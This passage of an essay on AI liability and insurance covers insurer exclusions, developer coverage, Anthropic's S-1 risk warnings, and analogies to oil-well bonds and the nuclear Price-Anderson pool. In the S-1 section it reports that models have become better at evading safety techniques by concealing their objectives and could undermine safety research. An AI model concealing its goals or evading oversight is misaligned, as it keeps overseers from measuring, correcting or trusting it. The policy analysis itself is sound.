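Catastrophes are mostly uninsured whether or not a policy mentions AI. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If a company with a $5 million limit per claim faces fifty lawsuits over one data breach, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all fifty combined.

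Developers seem to have bought little coverage. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.5 percent of Trout's benchmark. When Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books, Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds, although a copyright settlement is a poor guide to how insurers would treat an injury claim.

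Developers can also insure themselves. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own, but didn't have one when *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* appeared. A captive sets money aside for victims, but it doesn't bring in an outside insurer that loses money when the developer is careless. The main reason for hoping that insurance will improve safety is that an outside insurer has this money at stake. Trout would therefore not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a captive alone.

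The new AI exclusions depend on the technology, and the older ones on the kind of damage, not on whether a person or the model chose to do harm. General liability policies do exclude injuries that the policyholder intended, but a developer intends neither its users' crimes nor its models' attacks. The difference between misuse and misalignment could still matter indirectly. If a foreign army used a model to attack a bank, the bank's insurer could invoke the war exclusion, but it would have trouble doing so if the model had attacked on its own. The infrastructure exclusion would apply if either the army or the model shut down the power grid.

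### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, contains more than ninety pages on risks, including harm from AI misuse and from misaligned AI.

On misuse, Anthropic warns that it would suffer if its "safeguards fail to prevent such misuse" (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company mentions malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and notes that criminals have already used AI in major cyberattacks. It adds that misuse in biology could do even more harm.

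The warnings about misalignment are more unusual. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or weaken the training of its successors. Its models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

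A plaintiff could use both sets of warnings to show that the harm was foreseeable, but they would help her less in proving carelessness in a misalignment case than in a misuse case. If a company warned that its safeguards can fail, she could ask why it didn't build better ones. But a company that warned that nobody may be able to tell whether a model is aligned could argue that no reasonable precaution would have revealed the problem. She would then need Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing such a model can itself be careless.

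Anthropic treats misuse and misaligned AI together when it discusses liability and insurance. A severe incident could expose it to liability and regulatory costs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A catastrophic one might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that the company thinks its current policies may be insufficient. Anthropic thus agrees with the economists that its worst harms could exceed what insurers can pay.

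Companies have a reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders can sue over one that was left out. Anthropic's warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also warns that delaying or withholding a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position. This warning is more informative because it describes an incentive. Shareholders can see from it that caution costs money now, while the damages it might avoid are uncertain and far away.

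Anthropic's legal form could make it more careful than a company that only maximizes profit. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. A trust with no financial stake in the company also generally elects a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a stranger injured by a model would still need an ordinary tort claim.

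OpenAI's equivalent warnings are still confidential. The company ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

### Does liability shift spending toward misuse?

Liability probably shifts developers' spending toward preventing misuse, because rivals share the benefits of alignment research and most of the suits over deaths concern things a user did. This is inferred from incentives, not from developers' budgets.

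The figures that developers have published measure different things. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers for blocking dangerous requests increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24 percent. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on aligning superhuman AI, but it dissolved the team responsible the next year.

Even with complete accounts, safety spending would be hard to divide between misuse and misalignment. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it harder to misuse, but also shapes how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A system that monitors agents for hacking will catch some directed by criminals and some acting on their own. If a developer did spend more on preventing misuse, liability might not be the cause, because business customers and governments also ask for those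 safeguards.

### Oil wells in Texas

Other industries offer better evidence that a company's ability to pay affects safety. When an oil or gas well runs dry, the operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater. A small operator could instead go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. A 2001 Texas law closed most of the loopholes by requiring operators to post a bond, which is a guarantee, usually from an insurer, that pays if the operator doesn't. The bond was $25,000 for an operator with up to ten wells and $250,000 for one with a hundred or more.

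Judson Boomhower studied the change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), using state records on thousands of companies. Companies had to comply when they next renewed their annual registration, so he could compare similar companies that the rule reached at different times. About 6 percent of companies left the market almost at once. They were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records than those that stayed. Among the smallest 80 percent of those that stayed, oil production fell by about 4 percent. Small companies also abandoned fewer wells and broke fewer rules on protecting water. The largest companies, which produced most of the oil, hardly changed, because they could already pay for the damage they did.

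This is strong evidence for Shavell's model, and it suggests that compulsory insurance would improve safety at small AI companies that sell agents or adapt other people's models. Anthropic and OpenAI are more like the large oil companies when it comes to ordinary harms, so a bond would probably change little. They are like the small oil companies in a $1 trillion catastrophe, but nobody sells a bond that size. Bonds also work well for oil because insurers know roughly what plugging a well costs and can look up whether an operator has abandoned wells before. Insurers have no comparable data on pandemics started with a chatbot's help.

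### Small companies and subsidiaries

Liability can also change who does dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared industries that exposed workers to different levels of long-term hazards, such as carcinogens. They estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. A small corporation that handles a toxic substance can go bankrupt before workers file cancer claims, and the large company that buys its product doesn't have to pay.

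The study compares whole industries, so something else about hazardous industries may explain part of the increase. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) better isolates the effect of liability by comparing subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the ruling with subsidiaries in places where courts had already applied a similar rule. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent in the first group, apparently because those subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more.

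A developer can't easily move the training of a frontier model to a shell company, because training needs enormous amounts of money and hardware. It could more easily let small companies sell risky agents built on its model, or put its most dangerous tests in a subsidiary. Developers' contracts with their customers may limit this shift of risk. Anthropic has given some customers indemnities (promises to cover their losses) with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). If those promises cover more than copyright claims, they would return some of the risk to a company that can pay. They would not help if a slow-emerging harm, like that from asbestos, appeared after the developer itself had failed.

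### The nuclear industry's pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the closest existing model for insuring against AI catastrophes. Private companies would not build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. Congress therefore capped the industry's liability and required it to carry insurance.

The money now comes in two layers. Each operator buys $500 million of insurance for every site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, payable over several years. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion, close to Trout's estimate of the most that insurers would cover. Above that, operators owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do. Because a company with twenty reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another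 company's plant, it has a strong reason to care how other operators run their plants.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, credits this arrangement with much of the nuclear industry's self-policing. A single pool of insurers sells the liability coverage and sends engineers to inspect the plants. The pool has no competitors, so it can share its advice freely. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

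Trout proposes copying the main features for AI. Developers of frontier models would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable. Because the developer would pay no matter who was at fault, the scheme would cover a terrorist's misuse of a model as well as an attack by the model itself.

It is unclear how much of the nuclear industry's safety is due to the Act. Every commercial reactor in the country has operated under it, so there is no comparison group. Plants became safer after Three Mile Island, but regulators tightened their rules at the same time. Economists also disagree about how much the cap is worth to operators. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it amounted to a subsidy of about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes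 reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Engineers have studied reactor failures for decades, and experts' estimates still differ about tenfold, so the first premiums for AI catastrophes would be little better than guesses.

Developers' new wealth has also weakened part of the comparison. Trout wanted a liability cap well above what a developer could pay alone, with insurance making up the difference. Anthropic now has more than six times as much cash as commercial insurers would cover. Insurance would therefore add little to what Anthropic could pay victims, and would be useful mainly for the inspections. A nuclear-style pool could add more. If five developers each agreed to pay up to $20 billion for a catastrophe caused by any of them, the other four would provide up to $80 billion more for victims.

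It is doubtful that rival AI developers would help each other avoid accidents. Most utilities sold electricity in separate territories when the system developed, so a utility lost nothing by showing others how to avoid accidents. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an inspector from a shared insurer would see the methods they most want to hide from each other.

The Act's rule for deciding which accidents count also failed in its main test, Three Mile Island. Operators give up most of their legal defenses only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the federal regulator decided that the accident wasn't one. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but people who said radiation had made them ill couldn't rely on strict liability. Under an AI law with a similar threshold, someone would have to decide whether the Hugging Face break-in could easily have been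 a catastrophe, and OpenAI would have a strong incentive to argue that it couldn't.
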